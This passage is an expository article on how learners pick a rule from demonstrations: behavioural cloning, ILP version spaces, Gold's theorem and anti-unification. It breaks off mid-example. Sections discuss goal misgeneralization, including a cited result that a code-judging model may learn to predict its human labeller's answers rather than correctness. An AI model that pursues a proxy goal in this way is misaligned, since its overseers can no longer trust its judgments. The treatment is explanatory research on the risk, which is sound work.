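# Which rule does a learner extract from demonstrations? Lessons from symbolic program induction

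## Learning a rule from demonstrations, and learning the wrong one

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a skill from demonstrations, which are recorded choices or action sequences by someone who can already perform the task. A set of demonstrations usually fits more than one rule. If someone walks three times to the coin at the right-hand end of a room, they may be after coins or after whatever lies furthest to the right, and the recording fits both. Which rule the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one fitting answer to another.

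In inductive logic programming (ILP), the learner outputs a set of logical rules that a person can read. The candidate rules and the criteria for choosing among them are explicit, so researchers can compute, and sometimes prove, which rule a given learner will extract from given demonstrations.

### Imitation learning and behavioural cloning

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as an agent's attempt to acquire a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, called the expert. A policy is a function from states (the situations the agent can be in) to actions. In the simplest case, the expert supplies a dataset $D = \{(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_M,a_M)\}$, where each pair records a state and the action the expert took in it. Often the learner has no reward signal or doesn't use one.

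Behavioural cloning is the most direct method. It treats the pairs as an ordinary supervised-learning problem, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ that outputs probabilities, the learner adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

which is small when the policy gives high probability to what the expert did. The formula has no term for what the expert was trying to achieve. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes this part of the definition: cloning learns the mapping from states to actions without explicitly modelling a reward function.

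Bratko (1997) credits the phrase "behavioural cloning" to the AI researcher Donald Michie and says the method aims for clones that do the task reliably and are transparent enough to make the operator's skill explicit. Most clones are now neural networks, but many early ones were sets of if-then rules, often so large that they were hard to understand. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes experiments in a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times while the simulator logged about 90,000 control events, and a decision-tree program turned the logs into rules for each control. One pilot's elevator rule for take-off was roughly to hold the pitch level if the nose was already up past a small angle, and otherwise to pull back on the stick if the aircraft was moving.

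That rule gets the aircraft off the ground, but it contains nothing about the goal of the manoeuvre, which was to climb to 2,000 feet. Bain and Sammut connect this to the brittleness of their clones, which could fail entirely in situations outside the range of the training data. To fix this, they learned two separate theories, one of the pilot's goals (which nose angle to hold at a given height and distance) and one of the control movements that achieve them. This cut the take-off controller from 221 lines of code to 65, though on landing the new method had not yet matched the old one.

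Modern cloned policies have a similar weakness. Each action influences the next state, so small errors accumulate and carry the policy into states the expert never visited, a problem called covariate shift. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success in operation. Success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the system will meet.

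Inverse reinforcement learning targets the expert's goal directly, by inferring a reward function (a numerical score for what happens) that would explain the expert's behaviour. This alone does not establish what the expert wanted, because many reward functions can explain the same demonstration. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives this ambiguity as the reason for adding language instructions to the demonstrations.

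### Facts, rules and what it means to fit

ILP represents what the learner knows as statements. The building block is the atom: a predicate, which names a property or a relation, applied to one or more things. Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, use an example with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. The learner starts from six facts:

```
lego_builder(alice).    estate_agent(claire).    enjoys_lego(alice).
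lego_builder(bob).      estate_agent(dave).      enjoys_lego(claire).
```

These facts are the background knowledge, the material that the learner may use in its rules (background knowledge can also contain rules of its own). ILP usually adopts the closed-world assumption, under which anything not explicitly true counts as false. The absence of `enjoys_lego(bob)` thus means that Bob does not enjoy Lego. The examples are a separate input. Here `happy(alice)` is a positive example, and `happy(bob)`, `happy(claire)` and `happy(dave)` are negative ones. The learner's job is to find a rule such as

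```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The part before `:-` is the head of the rule, and the part after it is the body. The `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital letter is a variable that can stand for anyone. The rule means that anyone who is a Lego builder and enjoys Lego is happy.

A hypothesis $H$ is a set of one or more such rules. With $B$ for the background knowledge and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the positive and negative examples, the standard ILP problem is to find an $H$ for which

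$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-,$$

where $\models$ means "logically entails". A hypothesis covers an example when the example follows from the hypothesis together with the background knowledge, and it fits when it covers every positive example and no negative one. (With noisy data most systems settle for covering as many positives and as few negatives as they can.)

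Cropper and Dumančić test six candidate rules this way. "Lego builders are happy" fails because it wrongly covers Bob, and "People who enjoy Lego are happy" fails because it wrongly covers Claire. Three candidates apply only to estate agents, so they miss Alice. Only the two-condition rule above passes. The four people show every combination of job and enthusiasm, so at least one person rules out each of the other candidates, but demonstrations seldom cover every combination.

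### Turning a demonstration into examples

Before a recorded action can serve as an example in ILP, someone has to decide which predicate it illustrates. They also have to decide where the negative examples will come from, which is harder because demonstrations usually show only the task done correctly.

One answer is to include mistakes among the examples. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) teach a simulated robot to build towers of blocks, using both valid towers and invalid ones that have blocks in the wrong order or stand on a forbidden site. From these, the ILP system Popper learns rules such as `target_z(B,Z) :- material(B,M), stone(M), z1(Z)`, which assigns stone blocks to the bottom level. In *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, Sharifi and Fallah (2023) label examples by hand. They construct highway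 traffic situations and mark each one as a positive or negative example of, for instance, an unsafe move to the right-hand lane, relying more on their own knowledge of driving than on recorded driving. They use 768 positive and 256 negative examples for that rule. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses only positive examples, because it takes them from the state-action pairs that the agents produced.

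Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, infer the negative examples. They train a second agent that ignores whatever restrictions the expert obeyed, and look for states that this agent passes through and the expert appears to avoid. They reason that a valuable state an expert never enters is probably off limits. In a small navigation task, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions was 0.86 (the shared area divided by the combined area). The method relies on the experts obeying the restriction, and the overlap fell to 0.67 when 20% of the trajectories came from agents that ignored it, and to 0.40 at 30%.

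The example below uses a cruder form of the same inference. It treats any object that the demonstrator could have walked to but did not as a negative example. This is an assumption about the demonstrator that the recording cannot confirm. If a person likes two objects equally and takes the nearer one, the farther one would be wrongly labeled as negative.

### The coin example

A demonstrator acts in three scenes, each with two objects. Every time, the demonstrator walks to an object that is a coin, is yellow and is the rightmost thing in the scene, and ignores an object that has none of these properties. The learner has a predicate for each property and the following background knowledge:

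```
coin(a1).    yellow(a1).    rightmost(a1).
coin(a2).    yellow(a2).    rightmost(a2).
coin(a3).    yellow(a3).    rightmost(a3).
```

The ignored objects are `b1`, `b2` and `b3`. They appear in none of the facts, so by the closed-world assumption they are not coins, not yellow and not rightmost. The positive examples are `target(a1)`, `target(a2)` and `target(a3)`; the negative examples are `target(b1)`, `target(b2)` and `target(b3)`. The demonstrator is after coins, which makes the intended rule

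```
target(X) :- coin(X).
```

This rule fits: it covers all three positives and none of the negatives. But so do these two, and they are not the only others:

```
target(X) :- rightmost(X).
target(X) :- coin(X), yellow(X), rightmost(X).
```

The learner then faces a test scene with a yellow coin on the left and a red gem on the right, where the properties that always occurred together no longer do. Suppose also that the learner can reliably walk to whatever object its rule selects.

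| Rule the learner took away | What it selects in the test scene | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `target(X) :- coin(X).` | the coin | the intended behaviour |
| `target(X) :- rightmost(X).` | the gem | a wrong goal |
| `target(X) :- coin(X), yellow(X), rightmost(X).` | nothing | a failure to act |

The lower two rules are spurious, meaning they fit the demonstrations but depart from the intended rule in a new situation. Their departures are very different.

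### A wrong goal and a loss of capability

The walk to the gem is a small example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first empirical demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward $R$. They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when the agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward $R'$.

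To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two probabilities of the agent's path $\tau$ through the new environment. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is its probability under a mixture of goal-directed agents with different possible reward functions. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability under a mixture of devices, which are policies that pursue no particular goal. If the reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that gets stuck or moves aimlessly has instead lost its capability.

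In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the definition to any kind of learner and add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count an agent as capable if a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. The learner with the `rightmost` rule meets this condition. It is already very good at reaching the rightmost object, and replacing one predicate would make it walk to the coin instead.

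The three-condition rule is less clear-cut. Standing still is consistent with wanting yellow coins on the far right and finding none, but also with wanting any other absent object, or nothing. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal only if the agent does nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task, and standing still doesn't meet that test. So this is a failure to act, though milder than the usual capability failure because the walking routine still works and only lacks a target. It is also less dangerous than capably pursuing a wrong goal. An agent that stands still misses the coin, whereas Langosco and colleagues warn that one pursuing a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

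### The same ambiguity without a reward

The best-known cases of goal misgeneralization come from reinforcement learning, especially the video game CoinRun. An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end still ran to the end when the coin was elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the general condition, in which a proxy goal encourages much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in deployment.

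Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state a strict version of this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals $U$ and $\tilde U$ if both goals make exactly the same policies optimal under every training condition. They prove that, in such an environment, a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training may return one that pursues $\tilde U$ under other conditions, provided $\tilde U$ diverges substantially from $U$ there. The lemma doesn't give a probability for this outcome. It also applies only to methods that may return any of the agents that do equally well in training, whereas real learners have an inductive bias that may favour either the intended goal or the proxy.

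None of this depends on the learner having received a reward. Shah and colleagues illustrate the point with a hypothetical assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past bookings. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of three features: the cost, the number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. Alice's own weights are $(-1, -5, -3)$, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. The demonstrations are two bookings:

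| Booking | Alice's choice | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cost 7, non-stop, night | cost 4, one stop, night | cost 8, one stop, day |
| 2 | cost 8, non-stop, night | cost 5, one stop, night | cost 7, one stop, day |

With Alice's weights, the flights in the first row score $-10$, $-12$ and $-13$, so her choice scores highest. With the weights $(1, -5, 2)$, which describe someone who enjoys expensive night flights, the scores are $9$, $1$ and $3$, and the same flight still scores highest. Both sets of weights also pick her choice in the second row. Alice took the only non-stop flight both times, so we can learn a good deal from her bookings about how she weighs stops, but very little about how she weighs price or darkness. An assistant that learns the second set of weights makes no error on the data, yet it can later book the flight she would like least.

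The coin learner is in the same position. Its only evidence about the goal is what the demonstrator did, and in the three scenes a person who wants coins does the same thing as a person who always heads right. The examples are all correct, but they aren't varied enough to show which goal the demonstrator had.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account shows only that both goals are possible, and that which one emerges depends on the network's inductive biases and on accidents such as its random starting parameters. It is hard to say more than this about a neural network, but the coin example is small enough to examine in more detail. A person can write out the candidate rules that three predicates allow and check them against six examples. The learner chooses among the rules that fit by following an explicit instruction, such as "return the shortest", which a person can change before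 running it again. The list of candidates also depends on the language chosen for the rules. Cropper and Dumančić note that the space of hypotheses is infinite until someone restricts that language. A learner without the predicate `coin` could never state the intended rule.

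## Why examples alone do not settle the rule

The version space is the set of all rules in the learner's language that fit the examples. Computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out the idea in *Generalization as Search* (1982), which treats learning as a search through rules arranged from specific to general. For the three coin scenes, the version space is small enough to write out in full.

### Ordering rules from specific to general

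Roughly, one rule is more general than another if it applies to more things. Cropper and Dumančić compare hypotheses by how many examples each one entails. On that measure `target(X) :- coin(X)` and `target(X) :- rightmost(X)` tie, since each entails the same three. Much of ILP uses a finer test called θ-subsumption (theta-subsumption), which compares the rules themselves and goes back to Gordon Plotkin's work around 1970. Treat each rule as a set of atoms, keeping track of which atom is the head. Rule $C$ θ-subsumes rule $D$ if there is a substitution $\theta$, which replaces variables with names or other variables, such that

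$$C\theta \subseteq D.$$

Take these three rules:

```
target(X) :- coin(X).
target(X) :- coin(X), yellow(X), rightmost(X).
target(a1) :- coin(a1), yellow(a1), rightmost(a1).
```

The top rule subsumes the middle one because all its atoms appear in the middle rule. The middle rule subsumes the bottom one once `a1` replaces `X`. So a rule becomes more general when it loses a condition or when a variable replaces a name, and it still covers everything it covered before. The `coin` rule and the `rightmost` rule are incomparable because neither subsumes the other.

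Suppose the learner may state only one rule, whose body is a conjunction of some of the three properties. There are $2^3 = 8$ such rules. The one with an empty body makes every object a target, including the three that the demonstrator ignored, so it doesn't fit. The other seven do. The most specific of them has all three conditions, and the most general are the three rules with a single condition each. Mitchell's insight was that these two boundaries are enough to describe the whole version space. A rule belongs to it exactly when it lies between them, so the learner can store the boundaries and forget the rest. (Anti-unification, the subject of the next section, computes the most specific boundary directly.)

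Cropper and Dumančić distinguish top-down systems, which start from an overly general hypothesis and specialise it, from bottom-up systems, which start from an overly specific one and generalise it. The direction of search is itself an inductive bias. If each system stops at the first rule that fits, the top-down system returns a rule with one condition and the bottom-up system returns the rule with all three conditions.

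In the test scene, with a yellow coin on the left and a red gem on the right, the seven rules divide as follows:

- Three choose the coin: `coin`, `yellow`, and `coin, yellow`.
- One chooses the gem: `rightmost`.
- Three choose nothing: `coin, rightmost`, `yellow, rightmost`, and the rule with all three conditions.

Passing this test doesn't show that the learner has the intended rule, because two of the rules that choose the coin are spurious. A learner with the `yellow` rule would walk to a yellow gem, and one with the `coin, yellow` rule would ignore a silver coin.

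### Dropping every restriction

The learner above could express only conjunctions. Suppose instead that it can express any rule about the three properties, including rules with "or" and "not". Three yes-or-no properties give eight kinds of object, and a rule specifies which kinds to select. To fit the demonstrations, a rule must select objects with all three properties and reject objects with none. It can select or reject each of the other six kinds, so $2^6 = 64$ rules fit.

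For each kind of object missing from the demonstrations, 32 of these rules return yes and 32 return no. Reversing a fitting rule's output for one unseen kind gives another rule that fits, because no example concerns that kind. The rules therefore form pairs that differ only on that kind, so the split is even. If there are $n$ properties and the demonstrations cover $m$ kinds, then $2^{2^n - m}$ rules fit, and the same argument shows that they split evenly on each remaining kind.

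A language that allows "or" but not "not" falls between the two extremes. Eighteen of its rules fit the examples, counting as one any rules that select the same kinds of object.

| What the learner can express | Rules that fit | Coin only | Gem only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one conjunction | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| conjunctions joined by "or" | 18 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| any rule | 64 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

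The examples are the same in every row. The tilt towards the coin in the upper two rows comes entirely from the language.

This is the core argument of Mitchell's 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. By bias, Mitchell meant any basis, other than consistency with the examples, for choosing one generalization over another. A learner without bias has to treat all 64 rules alike, so it has no basis for classifying an unseen object. The online AI textbook artint.info describes the boundaries of this unrestricted version space. The most specific rule selects only the positive examples seen so far, and the most general rule selects everything except the negative examples seen so far. Neither rule helps classify a new object.

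Even a thousand more scenes like the first three would leave all 64 rules in place. How much a new kind of object helps depends on the language. Suppose the demonstrator walks to a red coin that isn't the rightmost object. Of the seven conjunctions, only `coin` covers it, so this single example settles the answer for all eight kinds. In the unrestricted language, the same example cuts 64 rules to 32, which still split evenly on each of the five remaining kinds, so most of the generalisation comes from the restriction to conjunctions.

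Such a restriction can also exclude the right answer. If the demonstrator wants "coins or gems", no conjunction of the three properties expresses that, and enough varied examples will leave the version space empty. According to Artint.info, one misclassified example can also empty it. The user can tell from an empty version space that something is wrong, but often there is no such sign. If the predicate `coin` is missing from the background knowledge, three spurious conjunctions still fit the coin scenes perfectly (`yellow`, `rightmost`, and the two together).

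Some biases can be better than others, which is consistent with Mitchell's argument. All biases would be equally good if the demonstrator's rule were drawn at random from the 64, each with the same chance, because any method of guessing would then be right half the time on an unseen kind of object. But real demonstrators favour some rules over others. Few people, for example, want an object exactly when it is yellow or rightmost but not both. artint.info's *7.6 Limitations* also concludes that learning is possible because some functions are likelier than others, though it still requires a bias. A bias is good to the extent that it matches what demonstrators tend to want, which we can't learn from counting the possible rules.

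### When no example can correct the learner

The coin learner has negative examples, but they depend on an assumption about why the demonstrator ignored certain objects. E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) showed that learning without negative examples has a limit that no choice of bias removes.

Johnson (2004) explains the set-up in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. A language is a set of strings, so the results also apply to the set of things a rule covers. The learner knows a class of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives an endless sequence of members of the target, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every member appears at least once. After each member, it guesses a language. It succeeds if from some point on its guess is correct and never changes, though it need not know it has reached that point. To learn the class,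 it must succeed for every language in the class and every permitted sequence.

Suppose a demonstrator collects coins from numbered rooms, and the examples are the numbers of the rooms visited. The candidate rules are "only room 1", "rooms 1 to 2", "rooms 1 to 3" and so on without end, plus "every room". We call the set of rooms from 1 to $n$ $L_n$ and the set of all rooms $L_\infty$.

A learner that always guesses the smallest set containing the rooms seen so far will eventually get every $L_n$ right, but it will never guess $L_\infty$. If a learner guesses $L_\infty$ from the start and the target is $L_5$, the guess is wrong, and no further visit to rooms 1 to 5 will contradict it. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, call this error over-generalization and identify it as the basic difficulty of learning from positive examples.

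Gold's proof shows that no learner can combine the two strategies, because any learner that succeeds on every finite set $L_n$ fails on the infinite set $L_\infty$. If such a learner sees room 1 over and over, it must eventually guess $L_1$, or it would fail on $L_1$. If it then sees rooms 1 and 2 repeatedly, it must eventually guess $L_2$ for the same reason. We can continue this way forever, adding the next room each time the learner guesses the current set. The full sequence includes every room, so it is a permitted sequence for $L_\infty$, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on $L_\infty$.

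Any class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language contains a chain like this. Given a list of the infinite language's members, the chain is the set of the first member, the set of the first two, the set of the first three and so on. So no learner can learn such a class from positive examples.

Johnson stresses that the theorem covers every possible learner, including those that prefer simple rules or treat the absence of an expected example as evidence. A bias only determines which of the languages the learner gets wrong. The learner fails because of how the languages nest inside one another, not because there are too many of them. Even an infinite class is trivially learnable if no two of its languages share a member.

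In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when learning from positive examples succeeds. Each language $L$ in the class needs a tell-tale, a finite subset $T \subseteq L$ such that no language $L'$ in the class satisfies

$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

Once the learner has seen all of $T$, it can safely guess $L$, because no smaller candidate is still possible. Each $L_n$ is its own tell-tale. But $L_\infty$ has none, since any finite set of rooms has a highest room number $n$ and so fits inside $L_n$. If the learner is a computer program, the tell-tales must also be computable. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out that their existence alone is not sufficient.

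Negative examples remove the obstacle. As Kalavasis and colleagues explain, a learner that has a numbered list of candidates and can check what each one contains can guess, at every step, the earliest candidate that agrees with all the labelled examples so far. Some example eventually contradicts each wrong candidate ahead of the target. In the room example, one label marking room 6 as off limits rules out $L_\infty$.

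The seven conjunctions in the coin example satisfy Angluin's condition, so a learner restricted to them can identify the intended rule from positive examples alone. A coin that is neither yellow nor rightmost is a tell-tale for `coin`, because none of the other six rules covers it. But Gold's criterion does not limit how many examples the learner may need. Johnson shows that if two candidates have members in common, a sequence can stay inside the overlap for any number of examples, so no learner can guarantee the right answer by a fixed time. The three coin scenes are such a sequence, because all seven rules cover every object the demonstrator chose.

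For the same reason, Johnson doubts that the theorem explains much about how children learn language. To succeed in Gold's sense, a learner must cope with every logically possible sequence of examples, while a child has to cope only with normal ones. Most demonstrators also aren't trying to mislead, and a learner can exploit this by assuming the examples are a random sample of what the rule covers. Later work has also relaxed the definition of success or given the learner more information. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes a version in which the learner may return a short list of candidates, and another in which it sees the steps by which a machine accepts each string, which makes much broader classes learnable. Seeing these steps is a little like having a demonstrator explain each choice.

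An imitator might not need to identify the rule at all. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that for any countable list of candidate languages, a learner can eventually produce new, valid members of the target language without ever working out which language it is. However, Kalavasis and colleagues showed that for most collections of languages, a learner cannot both avoid invalid outputs and cover everything valid. An imitator of this kind could behave acceptably while leaving out much of what the demonstrator would have done, like a learner that walks only to yellow coins on the far right.

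### Two goals that reward the same behaviour

The results so far concern sets of objects and strings. Friedl and colleagues prove a counterpart for goals, which concerns what they call goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals $U$ and $\tilde U$ make exactly the same policies optimal throughout training. The coin scenes meet this condition for the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the rightmost object". The condition is stricter than requiring both goals to fit the demonstrations. If a fourth scene contains two coins and the demonstrator takes the one on the right, the demonstration still fits both goals. But either coin satisfies "reach the coin", while only the right one satisfies "reach the rightmost object", so the two goals no longer make the same policies optimal.

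An ambiguous environment can produce the wrong goal. An agent that pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly under all conditions gets a perfect score in training, because whatever is best for $\tilde U$ there is also best for $U$. A training method that may return any agent with a perfect score may therefore return this one. By assumption, there is some other condition under which every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly on $U$, so the agent does very badly on $U$ there. This proof uses only half of the ambiguity condition, namely that the best policies for $\tilde U$ in training are also best for $U$, so it also covers the scene with two coins.

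The assumptions require agents to be perfectly optimal under every training condition, which real systems aren't, and they set no numerical threshold for "very badly". A training method that ranks all agents with a perfect score equally is like Mitchell's learner without a bias.

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from examples labeled by a human engineer. If every label is right, two rules fit the examples: predict whether the code is correct, and predict what the engineer would say about it. The rules give different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. In the coin example, anyone can settle which rule is meant by adding a scene with the coin on the left, but here the engineer can't correctly label the examples that would separate the two rules.

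If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, the result is worse. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent with a perfect training score then predicts the engineer's answers instead of the truth. The theorem needs two further assumptions, including that the agent's answers affect only its own score. As in a version space, a wrong label eliminates the rule "predict whether the code is correct" but still fits the rule "predict what the engineer would say."

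### What "may" leaves open

Friedl and colleagues conclude only that training with perfect labels *may* produce the wrong goal. They count a training method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could return either. Because this definition concerns only what the developers know, a method can meet it and still return the intended agent every time. Their conclusion therefore doesn't imply that the wrong goal is likely, or even about as likely as the right one.

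Consider two coin learners. One always returns the `coin` rule when it fits, and the other always returns the `rightmost` rule. The probability of a walk to the gem is 0 for the former and 1 for the latter. A developer who doesn't know which learner is running can truthfully say that it may go for the gem. In general, if $V$ is the version space and $W \subseteq V$ contains the rules that lead to the wrong goal in a new situation, then for a learner that always returns a fitting rule

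$$P(\text{wrong goal}) = \sum_{h \in W} P(\text{the learner returns } h \mid \text{the demonstrations}).$$

The lemma establishes that $W$ isn't empty, but it gives none of the probabilities in the sum.

Counting rules doesn't supply them either. Among the rules that fit the examples, the share that choose only the gem in the test scene is 1 in 7 if the language allows only single conjunctions, 1 in 18 if it also allows "or", and 1 in 4 if it has no restrictions. None of these languages is neutral, and weighting every rule in a language equally is itself a bias that few real learners have.

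The lemma shows that a perfect score in training is not enough to infer, as people often do, that the learner has the right goal. The inference also requires either that the training conditions distinguish the intended goal from the alternatives or that the learner prefers the intended goal when they don't.

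## Anti-unification: the most specific rule that covers the examples

Anti-unification computes the most specific boundary of the version space directly from the examples. It takes two expressions, keeps what they share and puts variables where they differ. Gordon Plotkin and John Reynolds each published the method in 1970. The result is a least general generalization (lgg), meaning that no other common generalization is strictly more specific. In *Least Generalizations and Greatest Specializations of Sets of Clauses*, Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf (1996) write that the appeal of this approach is being able to "generalize cautiously", but they also show that an lgg does not always exist.

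### Generalizing two terms

A term is a name, a variable, or a function symbol applied to other terms. Cerna and Kutsia (2023), in *Anti-unification and Generalization*, use the pair

$$f(a, g(a, b)) \quad\text{and}\quad f(c, g(c, d)).$$

To give these terms a meaning, read $f(u,v)$ as "pick up $u$, then do $v$" and $g(u,v)$ as "put $u$ on $v$". Let $a$ be a mug, $b$ a shelf, $c$ a book and $d$ a desk. Then one demonstrator picks up a mug and puts it on a shelf, and another picks up a book and puts it on a desk. The algorithm goes through both terms in parallel, from the outside in, and keeps a table of mismatches:

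1. Both terms begin with $f$. Keep $f$ and compare the arguments in order.
2. The first arguments, $a$ and $c$, differ. Write a new variable $x$ and enter the pair $(a,c)$ in the table under $x$.
3. The second arguments both begin with $g$. Keep $g$ and compare its arguments.
4. Here $a$ and $c$ meet again. The pair is already in the table, so write $x$ again.
5. The last arguments, $b$ and $d$, are a new mismatch. Write a new variable $y$.

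The lgg is $f(x, g(x, y))$, which means "pick something up and put that same thing somewhere". Replacing $x$ with $a$ and $y$ with $b$ gives the first term, and replacing them with $c$ and $d$ gives the second.

Without the table, the algorithm would write a fresh variable at step 4 and return $f(x, g(y, z))$. This also generalizes both terms, but it would equally describe someone who picks up a mug and puts down a book. Reusing $x$ preserves the fact that the two places held the same thing. The table must also record the order of each pair. The terms $f(a,c)$ and $f(c,a)$ contain the mismatches $(a,c)$ and $(c,a)$, so their lgg is $f(x,y)$. Using one variable for both mismatches would give $f(x,x)$, and neither term is an instance of that.

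No common generalization of the two terms is more specific than the algorithm's output. To see why, let $r$ be any common generalization. Wherever $r$ has a name or a function symbol, both terms have it too, so the algorithm keeps it. Wherever $r$ repeats a variable, each term has the same subterm in both places, so the algorithm meets the same pair twice and writes the same thing both times. The output is therefore an instance of $r$. Two terms always have exactly one lgg, apart from the names of the variables. Computing it takes linear time, according to *Anti-unification in Constraint Logic Programming* (Yernaux and Vanhoof, 2019).

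### From terms to rules

The same idea extends to rules, which logicians call clauses. Cropper and Dumančić give the procedure. Two atoms have an lgg only if they use the same predicate, in which case the algorithm generalizes their arguments as above. For two rules, it generalizes the heads, then compares every atom in one body with every atom in the other and keeps each lgg that exists. One table of mismatches serves for the whole rule. Take two of the coin demonstrations, written out as rules:

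```
target(a1) :- coin(a1), yellow(a1), rightmost(a1).
target(a2) :- coin(a2), yellow(a2), rightmost(a2).
```

The heads give `target(X)`, where `X` stands for the pair (`a1`, `a2`). The bodies give nine pairs of atoms, three of which have matching predicates, and the result is

```
target(X) :- coin(X), yellow(X), rightmost(X).
```

Usually an example is only a bare atom such as `target(a1)`, and everything else the learner knows about `a1` is in the background knowledge. Plotkin's relative lgg deals with this. If the background knowledge $B$ is a list of facts, the learner puts all of them into the body of each example and then generalizes:

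$$\text{rlgg}(e_1, e_2) = \text{lgg}(e_1 \leftarrow B,\; e_2 \leftarrow B).$$

Cropper and Dumančić work this out for a Bongard problem, a puzzle in which the solver looks for what several pictures have in common. One picture contains a circle and a triangle that points down, and the other contains only a triangle that points down. After they remove irrelevant facts, five facts describe the first picture and three describe the second, which makes 15 pairs of atoms. Four pairs have an lgg and one of those is redundant, leaving

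```
bon(X) :- contains(X,Y), triangle(Y), points(Y,down).
```

The shared variable `Y` makes this the right answer. With separate variables, the rule would require only that a picture contain something and that a triangle and a downward-pointing thing exist somewhere, possibly in another picture.

Unfortunately, this construction can be very large. If a predicate occurs $m$ times in one body and $n$ times in the other, it can occur $mn$ times in the lgg, and each further example multiplies that number again. The background knowledge in the coin example has three facts for each of three predicates, so before redundant atoms are removed, the relative lgg of two examples has $3 \times 3^2 = 27$ atoms in its body, and the relative lgg of all three has $3 \times 3^3 = 81$. With ten similar scenes and ten examples, the number would be $3 \times 10^{10}$. All but three of these atoms are redundant,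 because they either repeat known facts or concern objects unconnected with `X`, and a learner that removed them after each step would have no difficulty. But when the facts describe relations between objects, far fewer atoms may be redundant. Cerna and Kutsia note that the lgg of a set of clauses can be exponentially large in the number of clauses.

### How Golem kept the rules short

In 1990, Stephen Muggleton and Cao Feng built the ILP system Golem around the relative lgg. According to *Schema Independent Relational Learning* (2015), Golem computes relative lggs of pairs of examples and looks for a rule that covers as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. Two restrictions kept the computation manageable.

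Cerna and Kutsia report that if the background knowledge contains rules as well as facts, there can be infinitely many most specific relative generalizations and no single best one. Golem therefore replaced the rules with a finite list of facts that follow from them in a limited number of steps. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf confirm that a least generalization under relative subsumption always exists when the background knowledge is a finite list of facts about named objects.

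The other restriction, called ij-determinacy, applied to the learned rules. Whenever an atom in the body introduces a new variable, the earlier variables must leave only one possible value for it. The numbers $i$ and $j$ limit how long a chain of such atoms can get and how many terms each atom in it may involve. With $i$ and $j$ fixed, the length of the rule grows only polynomially.

This excluded some important applications. Muggleton, Santos and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2009), in *Towards a system based on asymmetric relative minimal generalisation*, point out that Golem could not learn chemical properties from descriptions of atoms and bonds. An atom can have several bonds, so "the atom bonded to this one" has no single value. Golem has the same limitation in a standard test problem where the learner must work out which trains are eastbound. The intended rule is that the train has a car that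 is both closed and short, but a train has several cars, so Golem cannot use the predicate `has_car`.

Their alternative starts from a long rule that describes one example in full and deletes atoms until the rule also covers a second example. The result can never be longer than the starting rule, so Golem's restriction is unnecessary. But the result is no longer unique and depends on which example comes first. In the train problem, the intended condition was a car both closed and short, and both trains had one. Starting from one train gave a rule that included this condition. Starting from the other gave a rule that required a closed car and two short cars, but did not require any one car to be both.

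### When "more general" means "implies"

All of this measures generality by θ-subsumption, which compares rules symbol by symbol and so misses some implications between them. Suppose a demonstrator visits numbered rooms, and `next(X)` is the room after `X`. The rule "if `X` is a target, so is `next(X)`" implies the rule "if `X` is a target, so is `next(next(X))`", since the first rule can be applied twice. But the first rule does not subsume the second, because no substitution turns the first into part of the second.

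Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf show that this can make the lgg too general. Their example, put in terms of rooms, is this pair:

```
target(next(next(a))) :- target(a).
target(next(b)) :- target(b).
```

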